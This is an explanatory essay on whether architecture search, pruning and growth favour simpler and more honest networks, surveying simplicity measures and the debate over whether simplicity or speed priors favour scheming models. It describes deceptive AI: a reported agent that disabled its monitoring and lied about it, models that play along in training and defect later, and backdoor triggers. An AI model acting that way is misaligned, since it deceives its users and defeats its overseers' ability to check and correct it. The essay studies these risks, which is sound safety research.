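# Does selecting a network's architecture by training loss favour simpler and more honest internal mechanisms?

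## The question, and what "simple" and "honest" mean here

Architecture selection is the automatic choice of a neural network's structure. A procedure adds parts, removes parts or compares whole candidates, and keeps what scores best. Engineers use it mostly to get accurate networks that need little compute to run. It also matters to AI safety researchers, because if these procedures produce networks with simpler internal workings, and if simpler workings are also more honest, then architecture selection would help to produce systems that people can trust. But simplicity might instead favour deception. Dishonest behaviour by AI systems is already on record. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an OpenAI agent removed a monitoring integration from a program and then falsely told its user that it had not.

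### Networks, losses and structures

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and a constant of its own (the bias), applies a simple fixed operation, and passes the outcome on. Training adjusts the weights and biases. The rest is the architecture, which consists of the number of units, the connections between them, and the operation each applies.

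A network is trained on examples with known answers. For a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, the answer is the next word of a text. The training loss is a number that measures how badly the network's outputs match those answers. An algorithm called gradient descent computes whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats this many thousands of times.

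People usually fix a network's architecture before training it. *Growing Networks with Autonomous Pruning* (de Lambilly and Duffner, 2026) describes three common ways to automate the choice. Architecture search trains and compares many candidates from a defined range of designs, which takes a great deal of computation. Pruning trains a network much larger than the task needs and then removes weights, though it rarely changes the number of layers. Growth starts with a small network and adds units during training, so the designer has to decide when and where to add them and what initial weights to give them. *ROOTS* (2026), a recent growth method, uses the gradients that ordinary training already computes to estimate how much each existing part contributes, and adds units where that estimate is highest for a given computational budget.

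It matters a great deal which number does the judging. Some procedures use the plain training loss. Others add a price on size. De Lambilly and Duffner attach to each weight a gate that can be open or closed, and minimise

L = L_pred + α · (number of open gates),

where L_pred is the ordinary loss and α sets the price of keeping a weight. Their network grows at intervals and shrinks in between, and on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it reached 99.44% accuracy with about 6,200 weights. The price had a side effect. When de Lambilly and Duffner gave new units outgoing weights of zero, so as not to disturb what the network had already learned, the pruning discarded all the new units, because they raised the price without yet improving any prediction. Random outgoing weights solved the problem. What survives selection can thus depend on details that have little to do with how useful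 a part might become.

### Why the loss leaves the choice open

A training set has three examples, in which the inputs 0, 1 and 2 have the answers 0, 1 and 2. One network multiplies its input by 1 and outputs the result, so its graph is a straight line. A second network does the same but also has an extra unit that computes max(0, x − 2), where x is the input. It adds five times that unit's output to its answer, so its graph bends upwards at 2. The extra unit outputs zero on all three examples, so both networks have a training loss of zero. For input 3, the first network outputs 3 and the second outputs 8.

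A procedure that uses only the training loss has no basis for choosing between them. Pruning could delete the extra unit without raising the loss, but the loss gives no reason to do so. A penalty on open gates breaks the tie, because the extra unit's two connections each add α to the bent network's total.

Countless weight settings can bring a large network's training loss to zero, but only some of them do well on new data (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, 2026). Testing on examples held back from training rules out some of these settings, but those that remain can still differ. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points to training procedures that give indistinguishable held-out accuracy but widely different behaviour once conditions change. *Position* (2026), which urges researchers to study training as well as the trained network, cites evidence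 that random variation between runs can produce distinct clusters of networks that generalize differently and have different internal mechanisms.

An inductive bias is whatever steers training towards one solution among several that fit the data equally well. A simplicity bias steers it towards simple solutions. "Simplicity bias" means little without a measure of simplicity, and researchers use at least four.

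### Four measures of simplicity

**Description length** is the number of bits needed to write something down in a fixed code. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025), Abudy, Well and colleagues encode a network by listing its units, their types and biases, and the connections between them, with every weight as a fraction. In this code the weight 1/10 is short. The smaller weight 0.02234 is long, because it equals 1117/50,000. The principle of minimum description length, or MDL, then says to choose the network that minimises

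|H| + |D:H|.

Here H is the hypothesis, which is the network, and |H| is the number of bits needed to write it down. D is the data, and |D:H| is the number of bits needed to write down the data for someone who already has the network. An answer to which the network gave a probability of one half takes one bit, one with probability one eighth takes three, and one with a probability near one takes almost none. Added up over the training set, |D:H| is the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss of a language model. Ordinary training therefore minimises |D:H| but not |H|. A network can bring |D:H| close to zero by storing its training answers one by one, but storing them adds bits to |H|, so the total hardly falls.

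The result depends on the code. *Simplicity arguments*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, discusses a version in which one imagines rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python and measuring the program's length. A different language gives a different length. Carlsmith finds it unclear when this difference matters, though theorists often dismiss it as a constant. The rewritten program can also be far shorter than a description of the network if the network carries out a neat algorithm in a messy way.

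**The number of active weights**, meaning weights that are not zero, is easier to measure. Sparsity is the share of weights that equal zero. Carlsmith prefers a related measure, the number of weights a network devotes to a given algorithm, partly because there is a plausible reason for training to favour algorithms that use few of them, which is that the remaining weights are free for other tasks. But few weights need not mean a short description. As Abudy and colleagues point out, a single weight with enough digits could encode an entire body of text. Conversely, a network with a million weights, all equal to 1, has a very short description.

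**The amount of computation** is the number of operations the network performs to produce an answer. In image networks it differs from the number of weights, because a convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position of the picture. One small classifier that Pakman and colleagues used has a first layer of 54 weights, which it applies at 784 positions, for about 42,000 multiplications. A later layer has 75,264 weights and uses each of them once. Reducing description length can also increase computation. A rule for calculating the digits of pi is shorter than a printed table of them, but it takes longer to produce a digit than to look one up.

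**The share of weight settings** that give the same function is the least intuitive measure. It is the probability that a network with a given architecture and randomly drawn weights behaves like the network of interest. The negative logarithm of that probability is a kind of description length, and *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) uses it that way. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the paper estimates the chance of drawing a network with nearly the same predictions at 1 in 10^360,000,000. The probability is extremely small for any trained network, so only comparisons are informative.

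The two toy networks show where such differences come from. Suppose both functions are computed by the architecture with the extra unit, and its four numbers are drawn at random from a fixed range. The network produces the straight line on inputs of zero or more, within a small error, if the direct weight lands near 1 and the extra unit is inactive, as it is for a large portion of its settings. The bent line requires three quantities to land near their targets: the direct weight, the point where the bend begins and its steepness. Halving the permitted error therefore cuts the share of settings that produce the straight line to about half, and the share that produce the bent line to about an eighth. An early study of real networks, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), drew up to 100 million weight settings for a small network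 and found that functions with more compressible outputs turned up far more often.

Gradient descent may not pick functions in proportion to their share of weight settings. Pakman and colleagues compared it with random sampling of networks that fit their training data perfectly, using training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. Gradient descent generalized better, but its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew, so the architecture seems to account for more of the result when there is more data. Using the share of weight settings to measure simplicity can also be circular. Carlsmith warns against calling something simple just because it has a high prior probability, since "training favours the simple" then becomes true by definition. Researchers can avoid this only by checking the share against an independent measure of simplicity, as the 2018 study did with compression.

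### What makes a mechanism honest

Honesty is different from accuracy. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, call a model accurate when its belief matches the facts, and say it lies when it states something other than its belief, intending the listener to accept it. A weather model that wrongly represents tomorrow as rainy and predicts rain is inaccurate but honest. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, similarly distinguish a system that gives convincing answers it knows to be incorrect from one that makes a mistake, though they use "know" in a very broad sense.

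An honest mechanism is an internal computation that answers from what the network represents as true, and that works the same way whether or not the network is being trained or watched. Some researchers prefer definitions that don't refer to inner states. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) says a system deceives when its signals lead someone to believe something false and to act in ways that benefit the system. Observers can check much of this without looking inside the system. But the survey's formal definition compares the listener's belief with the system's own, so it still depends on what the system represents as true.

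That question is often hard to answer. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" wherever researchers cannot tell what a model assesses to be true. Ren and colleagues address this for language models by first putting the model in a situation that rewards a false answer, then asking about the same fact several times in neutral terms and treating a consistent reply as the model's belief. This method cannot be used on a small digit classifier, which usually has no identifiable belief separate from its output. Experiments on small networks can therefore measure generalization but seldom honesty.

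Suppose a network reads the sensors in a warehouse and reports whether the door is shut, and every report it gave in training was correct. An honest mechanism would explain that record. So would a memorised table, which matches each training input to a stored answer and has no basis for handling new ones. Pakman and colleagues recall a 2017 demonstration by Zhang and colleagues that image networks can fit labels assigned at random, where memorising is the only way to succeed. A shortcut would also explain the record. If all the recordings of an open door came from the day shift, the network could rely on the brightness of the picture, and would then report "shut" when the door was open at night. Or the network may contain a hidden trigger, also called a backdoor, that makes it report "shut" whenever a certain sticker is in view, though it reports correctly otherwise. The extra unit in the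 bent network is similar but harmless, and is inactive across the whole training set. Finally, the network may be scheming, which means behaving well in training as a means to a different, later goal. It would represent the state of the door correctly, but report it correctly only for as long as that served the goal.

Only some of these are dishonest. When a memorised table or a shortcut makes the network report "shut" for an open door, the report is false, but nothing inside the network represents the door as open. A hidden trigger may be a similar crude association, or it may override a correct internal representation, and the outputs alone do not show which. Scheming fails the definition of honesty even when every report is true, because the reports depend on the network's situation.

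Better feedback would not fully solve this. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct, because the same feedback also fits an agent that simulates its evaluator. The proof concerns strategies that do not favour some equally capable agents over others. A simplicity bias does favour some over others, which could make an honest agent either more or less likely.

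### Three claims in one

The idea that architecture selection promotes honesty bundles together three claims, and each can fail while the others hold:

1. Selecting a network's structure by its loss yields simpler networks.
2. Simpler networks generalize better.
3. Networks that generalize better are more honest.

The toy example casts doubt on whether selection favours simplicity when the plain loss is the only criterion. De Lambilly and Duffner warn that each growing step may add redundant parts, so a grown network can end up larger than an equally accurate one of fixed size. A network's architecture also doesn't determine its internal mechanisms. For example, the networks that *ROOTS* grows are slightly less accurate than networks with the same final architecture trained from scratch.

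The link from simplicity to generalization has better support. Scherlis and Belrose found that networks that had overfitted their data occupied a smaller share of weight settings than networks that generalized well. But the simplest solution can be a shortcut that passes every test drawn from the same conditions as the training data. For example, detecting the brightness of a picture is simpler than detecting the position of a door.

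Ren and colleagues compared 27 language models from early 2025 or earlier. Models trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87), but they also tended to lie more often under pressure (the correlation between computation and honesty was −0.60).

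## The argument that simpler models are more likely to deceive, and the replies

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the transcript of a talk, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger made an influential case that simplicity favours deception. Hubinger expects ordinary training to produce schemers by default, partly because a schemer's goal can be simpler than the goal its developers intended.

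A schemer behaves in training exactly as an honest model would, so both have the same training loss, and which one training produces depends on the inductive bias. Hubinger compares this to training a classifier on blue objects of one shape and red objects of another. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape would work equally well, but in practice the network learns to sort by colour.

### The simplicity argument

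Hubinger assumes training so varied and demanding that a model can do well only by understanding the world, including what its developers want. Three kinds of model would then score equally well. The first has the intended goal built in. The second has the goal of finding out what its developers want and doing it. The third, the schemer, has some unrelated long-term goal, such as making paperclips, and does what its developers want so that it can pursue that goal later. Hubinger illustrates them with three people who follow the Bible: Jesus, who already wants what God wants; Martin Luther, who studies the text in order to obey it; and Blaise Pascal, who would rather do mathematics but is afraid of hell.

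The argument then divides up each model's complexity, measured by the length of the code needed to write its algorithm down:

complexity of model = complexity of world model + complexity of optimisation procedure + complexity of goal.

The world model is what the network has learned about how things work, and the optimisation procedure is how it finds ways to reach a goal. All three models need both. Hubinger takes these parts to be essentially the same in each model, which leaves only the goals to compare.

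A model with the intended goal built in must contain a full description of that goal, which could be long. A model that looks up what its developers want needs only a description of where to look, but this must be exact, because "whatever this person says" and "whatever the head of the company says" sometimes differ. A schemer can have any long-term goal, so training can give it the one with the shortest description. Making the intended task more complicated lengthens the goal descriptions of the two well-meaning models but not the schemer's. Hubinger concludes that for a complicated enough task, the schemer is the simplest model that does well, although it needs more computation for each answer.

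The argument is weaker where the intended goal is simple. Carlsmith quotes other work in which Hubinger and co-authors judge that predicting the next word is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. So Hubinger is less worried about the first stage of training a language model, when the model only predicts text, than about later stages that train it to win people's approval.

### When the route matters

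Comparing finished models makes sense only if training reliably ends at the simplest one, whatever happens along the way. Hubinger calls this low path dependence. Some evidence for it comes from grokking, in which a small network trained on arithmetic performs poorly for a long time and then learns an exact algorithm. More comes from work by Mingard and colleagues suggesting that gradient descent finds a given network about as often as random sampling would.

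When training is highly path-dependent, similar runs can produce very different models. Researchers who fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early language model, on the same data found that some generalized similarly and others quite differently. Hubinger leans slightly towards thinking path dependence is low, but he expects schemers either way.

The argument for the path-dependent case follows a single model through training. Suppose developers want it to collect gold coins in a video game where the coin always lies at the right-hand edge. The model first learns a stand-in for that goal, such as moving right. Harder levels expose the difference between the two, and gradient descent corrects the stand-in, but each correction helps less than the last. Meanwhile, the model keeps learning about the world, including that it is in training and what its developers want. Its knowledge then captures the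 intended goal more accurately than its own goal does.

Gradient descent could raise the score of a model with a flawed goal by slowly refining that goal. Hubinger thinks extending the flawed goal into the distant future would be a shorter change with the same effect. A model with a long-term goal has a reason to use everything it has learned about training to score well now. Its score then no longer depends on what the goal is, so gradient descent would barely correct it. This argument doesn't require the finished model to be simple, so an experiment showing that pruning yields simpler networks would not count against it.

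Carlsmith points out a tension between the two stories. If training strongly favours simple goals and the path it takes doesn't matter, it should produce a schemer with the simplest possible long-term goal, even one that never came up in training. A model trained on gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, which Carlsmith finds implausible. And if training would simplify a schemer's goal anyway, the model could not protect that goal by pretending to be aligned, so it would have less reason to scheme. One could reply that goals prominent in training count as simpler, but this would also favour the intended goal, which is especially prominent.

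### A million parameters, or fifty bits

Even if a schemer's goal is simpler, the difference might be too small to matter. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of rewritten code, while Carlsmith mostly counts parameters (weights and biases) and observes that Hubinger doesn't always keep the two measures apart. A goal that is simpler by one measure may not be simpler by the other.

Carlsmith first estimates how many parameters a model needs to represent a concept. He considers a language model with a trillion parameters and assumes that at most 1% of them, or ten billion, represent concepts about as complex as honesty, and that the model has learned at least 10,000 such concepts. Honesty would then take up at most about a million parameters. A schemer whose goal needed only one parameter would save at most about a million, or roughly a millionth of the network.

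A schemer would not save parameters by leaving out the concept of honesty, because it has to understand honesty in order to fake it. Any saving would have to come from the parameters that point the model's motivation at one concept rather than another. Carlsmith imagines the concepts as numbered entries in a database. If there are 2^50 of them, about a quadrillion, a 50-bit label can pick out any one. At one parameter per bit, pointing at an honest goal would take at most about 50 more parameters than pointing at the simplest schemer's goal, or one part in 20 billion of a trillion-parameter network. Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals, but that the advantage may be very small.

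Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on how training favours simplicity. Simplicity might help only by freeing parameters that can improve the model's score, in which case 50 spare parameters in a trillion would make almost no difference. Or training might favour simplicity directly. As Carlsmith understands Hubinger, the probability that training selects a model reflects how simple the model is. If each extra bit halves that probability, a 50-bit advantage makes the schemer about 10^15 times as likely, however large the network is. In his talk, Hubinger measures the problem in bits for this reason. A disadvantage of 10 bits might be easy to overcome, while one of 10,000 could require a fundamental change in how people train models.

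Training can still produce a non-schemer even if possible schemers vastly outnumber non-schemers. In his discussion of counting, Carlsmith supposes that there are 2^100 schemers for every non-schemer and that each step of gradient descent at least halves the set of candidates. A hundred extra steps would then make up the difference, and a very large training run may well have more than a million. But the extra steps help only if something in training favours the non-schemer, for example because scheming takes extra computation.

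### Does scheming need extra machinery?

These estimates assume that schemers and honest models differ only in their goals. A listener at Hubinger's talk objected that a schemer should be more complex, because it must have its own goal and also model the training process. Hubinger answered that a schemer needs more computation but not a longer description, because its weights don't have to specify what the developers want. It infers this from its world model as it runs, using the same planning ability that any capable model would have.

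Carlsmith is not convinced, because reasoning about why a high score is useful, or about when to stop pretending, might need extra parameters, especially in a network whose goals and planning are mixed together. The bend in the previous section's network never affected a training answer, but it made that network much rarer among random weight settings. Some of a schemer's weights would likewise have to encode its rule for when to defect.

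Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) note in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that simplicity arguments have usually concerned only the goal, not the rest of the weights. They suggest that one general motive can guide a model through every situation in training, and may take fewer parameters than many separate habits. But they also point out that a schemer that never gets a chance to defect in training carries machinery it never uses, and the network would be simpler without it. Removing that machinery would leave a model that seeks reward, the score that reinforcement learning raises, for its own sake. That model would no longer be a schemer, but it might still say false things whenever they scored better.

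Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the division into parts. They doubt that training produces an all-purpose engine that pursues whatever goal is placed in a separate slot. Such an engine would have to retain information that is useless for its current goal but might be useful for another. A network trained as a whole for one task also generally outperforms one assembled from reusable modules. On their view, a network learns many context-specific habits, and "goal" is a label people give to the resulting behaviour. If so, Hubinger's equation has no separate goal term to compare. Alignment researcher John Wentworth objected in the essay's comments that evolution also shaped organisms as wholes, yet they turned out very modular.

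### Counting schemers and counting overfitted networks

A related argument is based on the number of possible schemers. In Carlsmith's strict version, a model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well in training, whereas a schemer can score well with almost any long-term goal. Most of the models that score well are therefore schemers, and training will probably produce one. Carlsmith puts more weight on a "hazy" version, which says that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a good reason to think that training avoids them.

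Belrose and Pope respond with a parallel argument that leads to a false conclusion, that training should produce networks that overfit. In this argument, there are more ways to overfit than to generalize, because a network that overfits only has to match its training examples and can do anything elsewhere, while a network that generalizes has to compute something fairly specific.

Belrose and Pope quantify this with an experiment in which a network learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, which gives 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign a sum to every pair, or about 10^430,100,828. Fixing the 992 training answers still leaves about 10^430,096,561. Virtually all of these get most other sums wrong, yet the trained network generalized. Networks can represent solutions that fail on new data, but ordinary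 training somehow avoids them. As evidence that such networks exist, Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on new data and got near-perfect training accuracy with test accuracy no better than chance.

Belrose and Pope think the argument fails because it relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility in the absence of a reason to favour some. The probability of an event then depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" would give every event a probability of one half. They put the chance that future AI systems start scheming spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

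Carlsmith answered in the comments on the essay with an analogy. Bob ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing else should think it quite likely that Bob ate Chinese food. Suppose we then learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses. This shows that counting can mislead, but we learn little about where he ate. To rule out schemers, one would have to identify the property of generalizing networks that training favours, and then show that schemers lack it. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but whether schemers are simple is the point in dispute. A preference for models that behave consistently on old and new data doesn't clearly rule out schemers either, because a schemer pursues the same goal on both.

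Hubinger replied in the same comments that the parody relies on counting functions, or complete tables of inputs and outputs, when it should rely on counting the programs that compute them. Suppose every program is a string of 100 bits. A rule for addition takes up 20 bits and ignores the other 80, so 2^80 strings contain it. Memorising the examples takes up 60 bits, and the remaining 40 determine the answers to all other sums. Only 2^40 strings memorise the examples this way, even though they compute many different functions. Counting programs therefore predicts that networks will generalise, as they do.

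The same kind of count can favour schemers. Suppose the honest goal takes 20 bits to specify and any particular schemer's goal takes 25, of which 10 make it a long-term goal and 15 settle which one. Each schemer is then more complex than the honest model, but any setting of the 15 bits gives a schemer, so schemers outnumber honest models by 2^10, or about a thousand to one. This depends on "some long-term goal" taking fewer bits than the honest goal, which Hubinger presents as an assumption that others could contest. Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, noted, and Hubinger agreed, that the count also includes only one goal that scores well without scheming, when there might be many that closely track reward.

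For neural networks, the natural equivalent of counting programs is to measure what share of weight settings produces each behaviour, and this also predicts generalization. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports experiments with handwritten digits and small photographs, in which some networks also had to fit deliberately mislabelled examples. Those networks typically occupied much smaller regions of weight space, and adding mislabelled examples equal to about 3% of the training set was enough to show a difference. Scherlis and Belrose still think gradient descent probably doesn't select real networks strictly in proportion to such shares. Neither paper compares a schemer with an honest model. Hubinger would be happy to count over weight settings, but thinks researchers don't yet understand them well enough to do it for schemers. Belrose wouldn't call that a counting argument, because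 it would use the distribution from which training draws its starting weights rather than appeal to indifference.

### From Turing machines to gradient descent

Hubinger's way of counting comes from the theory of Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory. If coin flips determine the bits of a program, a particular n-bit program has probability 2^−n, so short programs get most of the probability. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that no real computer can run, starts from these probabilities and shifts them towards the programs that best predict the data.

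In the exchange under the essay, Belrose denied that this reasoning carries over to neural networks. Belrose wrote that deep learning does not approximate Solomonoff induction in any meaningful sense, and that an obviously wrong formalism is worse than none. The two differ in that ordinary training adjusts the weights of a network of fixed size, whereas Solomonoff induction considers programs of every length. Hubinger answered that the formalism served to catch errors in reasoning, much as a proof checker does, and was not in itself strong evidence that models will deceive.

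Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, first described a version of the deception problem that applies to Solomonoff induction, and Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument. A short program can simulate an entire universe. Conway's Game of Life, for example, produces complex patterns on a grid of cells from a few simple rules. Agents with preferences may evolve in some of these universes. If they realise that someone elsewhere is basing decisions on Solomonoff induction, they have an incentive to change the predictions by altering what their universe outputs.

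Solomonoff induction is very different from a trained network. Any real machine could only approximate it, and Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) acknowledges that the argument may or may not apply to the approximation. A tight limit on running time would presumably exclude programs that must simulate a universe before predicting anything. Carlsmith doubts that arguments assuming unlimited computation deserve much weight. Belrose is willing to grant that the Solomonoff prior is malign, and takes this as a reason not to use it as a model of machine learning.

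Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT NN generalisation out of distribution*, compares a predictor that weighs up all programs within certain limits on length, memory and running time with one that weighs up all possible settings of a network's weights. Bushnaq guesses that the program-based predictor can do about as well as the network-based one, because a computer with enough resources can simulate a network. The reverse is probably false in general, because some architectures cannot simulate a computer. It might hold for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, when they write out their reasoning step by step, but Bushnaq has not yet managed to prove this.

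One of the obstacles affects Hubinger's count. A program can ignore its spare bits, but in a network it is hard to ensure that the computation stays the same whatever values the spare weights take. The 80 free bits in the example above might therefore not be free in a network, which would shrink the advantage of short algorithms. Bushnaq's results also concern ideal Bayesian learning, which gradient descent matches only roughly.

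### What each side would have to show about grown and pruned networks

Architecture selection somewhat weakens Belrose's objection. Growing and pruning vary the size of the network, so they resemble a search over programs of different lengths more closely than ordinary training does. Pruning also removes spare weights that might otherwise interfere.

But penalising active weights is different from penalising the length of code. Hubinger treats a model's size as a limit on how much computation it can do, so on this view pruning comes closer to favouring speed than simplicity. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger argues that larger networks are more biased towards simplicity, because they can also run short algorithms that take a lot of computation. By that reasoning, growing a network should make scheming more likely, and pruning should if anything make it less likely.

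Extending Hubinger's argument to pruned networks would therefore require showing that a schemer's short goal saves more weights than the machinery for scheming adds. A direct test would take two models that perform equally well, only one of which is a schemer, prune both until their loss begins to rise, and compare how many weights remain. Both models would need to understand the world well and know something about their own training, so digit classifiers would not be suitable.

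Critics would need more than evidence that pruned networks do well on new data, since a schemer could do well there too. The point about unused machinery is a better argument, but it applies only to parts that do nothing in training. Pruning might therefore remove a schemer's rule for when to defect, but it would keep the reasoning that leads the schemer to play along. On Hubinger's account, that reasoning produces the schemer's good answers in training, so removing it would raise the loss. Belrose and Pope would also have to show that a penalty on every weight still disfavours a separate goal slot, since such a penalty might favour one general planner over many separate habits.

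Both sides would also have to account for path dependence. A grown network gains capacity in stages, so a crude early goal might become fixed before the network has room for a better one. Pruning starts from whatever goal training has already given the network. Repeated runs on the same data, grown or pruned to the same final size, would show how much this matters. If the runs produced different internal mechanisms, developers could not tell which mechanism they would get from comparing the simplicity of finished networks.

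## Whether penalising computation favours honest answers

Pruning limits how much computation a network can do. A schemer needs more computation than a model that has the intended goal, partly because it has to keep checking whether it is still in training. Penalising computation might therefore remove schemers even if selecting for simplicity favours them.

A speed prior is a preference for algorithms that do little computation. Its versions differ in how they measure computation. The review *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* lists as measures the average and maximum number of steps a program takes, and the size and depth of a Boolean circuit. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates, each of which turns a few bits into one bit by a fixed rule such as AND or OR. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to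 an output. Of these measures, circuit size is the closest to what pruning reduces.

### What scheming costs in computation

In 2018 Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could contain a schemer, and suspected that it could not. If part of a circuit reasons its way to the conclusion "I should predict well", a smaller circuit could predict well without that reasoning, and so could never reason its way to a different conclusion. A proof is hard to find because it may be impossible to separate a schemer's scheming from its useful work. But the conjecture requires only that a smaller circuit exists, even if nobody can construct it.

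Carlsmith estimates how much computation a schemer's extra reasoning would take. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 sequential steps on each input. If the decision to play along takes at least ten steps, it uses about 0.1% of the sequence. He estimates that a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters. He therefore thinks the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the advantage of the simpler goal. But these are percentages of different resources, and how they compare depends on how strongly training favours saving each. He adds that both effects could be too small to matter next to such choices as when to stop training.

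The ten steps don't include looking for a chance to defect. Carlsmith compares a closely monitored schemer to someone planning a theft in a police state, where officers constantly set traps and the thief would have to examine every apparent opportunity carefully. A model with memory could store the decision to play along instead of repeating the reasoning, but it would still have to look out for opportunities. Storing the decision is also risky, because gradient descent might keep the decision, which produces good behaviour, and discard the goal behind it.

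Yoshua Bengio and colleagues hope to combine both kinds of pressure. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system that explains data with theories and gives longer theories exponentially less prior probability. Ten extra bits of hidden instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less likely. A neural network works out what the theories imply, and it always has less computing power than it could use, so any computation it devoted to a secret plan would make its other predictions less precise. However, the length penalty applies to each hidden agenda separately, and the counting arguments suggest that there could be a great many of them. The limit on computing power also works only where the network is actually short of it.

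If developers limit the maximum number of steps a program can take, it has time to spare on every input easier than the hardest one. Paul Colognese, who argues in *Deception I ain't got time for that* (2022) that speed priors disfavour deception, therefore prefers to penalise the average number of steps. Pruning an ordinary network is more like limiting the maximum, because the network performs the same operations on every input. The capacity it needs for hard inputs could then serve other purposes on easy ones.

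### A small circuit that has to learn

Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) answers Christiano's question with a counterexample:

1. Take a large set of tasks of the form "here are some labelled images, now label this new one". If there are enough of them, storing all the answers would take too many gates. The smallest circuit that does well then contains a learning procedure, which searches for a model that fits the examples and runs it.
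2. Suppose that on at least one of these tasks, the model that the procedure finds is deceptive.
3. Join all the tasks into one. The joined task starts by picking one of the original tasks at random, and a circuit's score is its average over all of them.
4. The smallest circuit that reaches a given score on the joined task is the same circuit as before, including its learning procedure. On the bad task it still finds and runs a deceptive model. There is therefore a single task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively.

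The circuit as a whole isn't a schemer, because it searches for a good model on every task, but on one task the easiest model to find is a bad one. Penalising the circuit's size doesn't prevent this, because the quickest search seldom finds the model that runs fastest. Suppose a search tries programs in order of length, and a task can be solved by either a 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps or a 30-bit program that runs for 100. There are about a million 20-bit programs and about a billion 30-bit ones. Continuing to the faster program would save 900 steps but could take a billion more trials, so a search that has to be quick will stop at the slower one. Fast searches therefore tend to find short programs, and according to Hubinger the shortest capable programs are likely to be schemers.

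A reader of the essay pointed out that the proof works for any property, not just deception, and never uses the assumption that the circuit searches. Joining the tasks only turns a set that contains one bad task into a single task. The argument depends on the essay's assumption that the smallest circuit for some natural set of tasks would deceive on at least one of them. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, and replied that the essay describes a search to make this assumption plausible.

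Another reader doubted that the smallest circuit would search at all. A circuit without unnecessary computation should leave out the search and contain its result instead. People train image classifiers because they don't know how to write them directly, but a circuit that already contained a classifier would be faster than one that had to learn it each time. For a set of tasks, the circuit could first identify the task and then apply the right solution.

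Hubinger accepts that a table of stored answers would probably need less computation than a learning procedure when there are only a few tasks. But the table grows with every task, while a learning procedure can handle each new one with the same amount of computation, so at some point learning needs less. Large tables do especially badly when computation is measured by circuit size, which includes the gates for every entry, whether or not a given input uses them. Hubinger's example is finding the lowest point of any convex function (roughly, a bowl-shaped curve). Gradient descent can do this for all such functions, and for a large enough collection it is hard to see how stored answers could need less computation. The reader conceded that a plain table would fail, but still expected good problem-specific rules to beat learning from scratch.

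The first assumption seems reasonable for a system that must handle very varied tasks. Hubinger also cites work by Ortega and colleagues suggesting that a system can pick up a learning procedure without anyone intending it. One of their conditions is that the system has limited capacity, which pruning would ensure. The evidence for the second assumption, that the learning procedure would find a deceptive model, is much weaker because it relies on the disputed argument about simple goals.

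Passing the speed prior on to the inner search would block the counterexample. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* describes how to do this as the central unsolved problem. Hubinger remarks in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) that simplicity priors may have the same problem, since the simplest search procedure need not use the measure of simplicity by which it was selected. Hubinger still thought then that favouring speed more would make systems safer overall, though perhaps with some loss of performance. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) gives a more hopeful assessment of combining the two pressures. By early 2024, Hubinger had concluded that favouring small circuits doesn't get rid of scheming.

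Growing a network is another way to favour less computation. The 2022 review suggests adding a penalty on the total size of a growing network to the loss, and also describes Colognese's idea of training at slowly increasing sizes until a model performs well. If an honest model needs slightly less computation than a schemer, it should reach that level of performance first. But this requires size increases smaller than the difference between the two, and a sharp threshold for "performs well". If the difference is only about 0.1%, as in Carlsmith's example, random variation between training runs could easily hide it. According to the review, the method is also too expensive to compete with ordinary training.

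### The direct translator and the human simulator

A model can also give dishonest answers without scheming. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. Its reporter can access the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" If a thief is going to put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the predictor must somehow represent this to forecast the video correctly, and a good reporter would reveal it.

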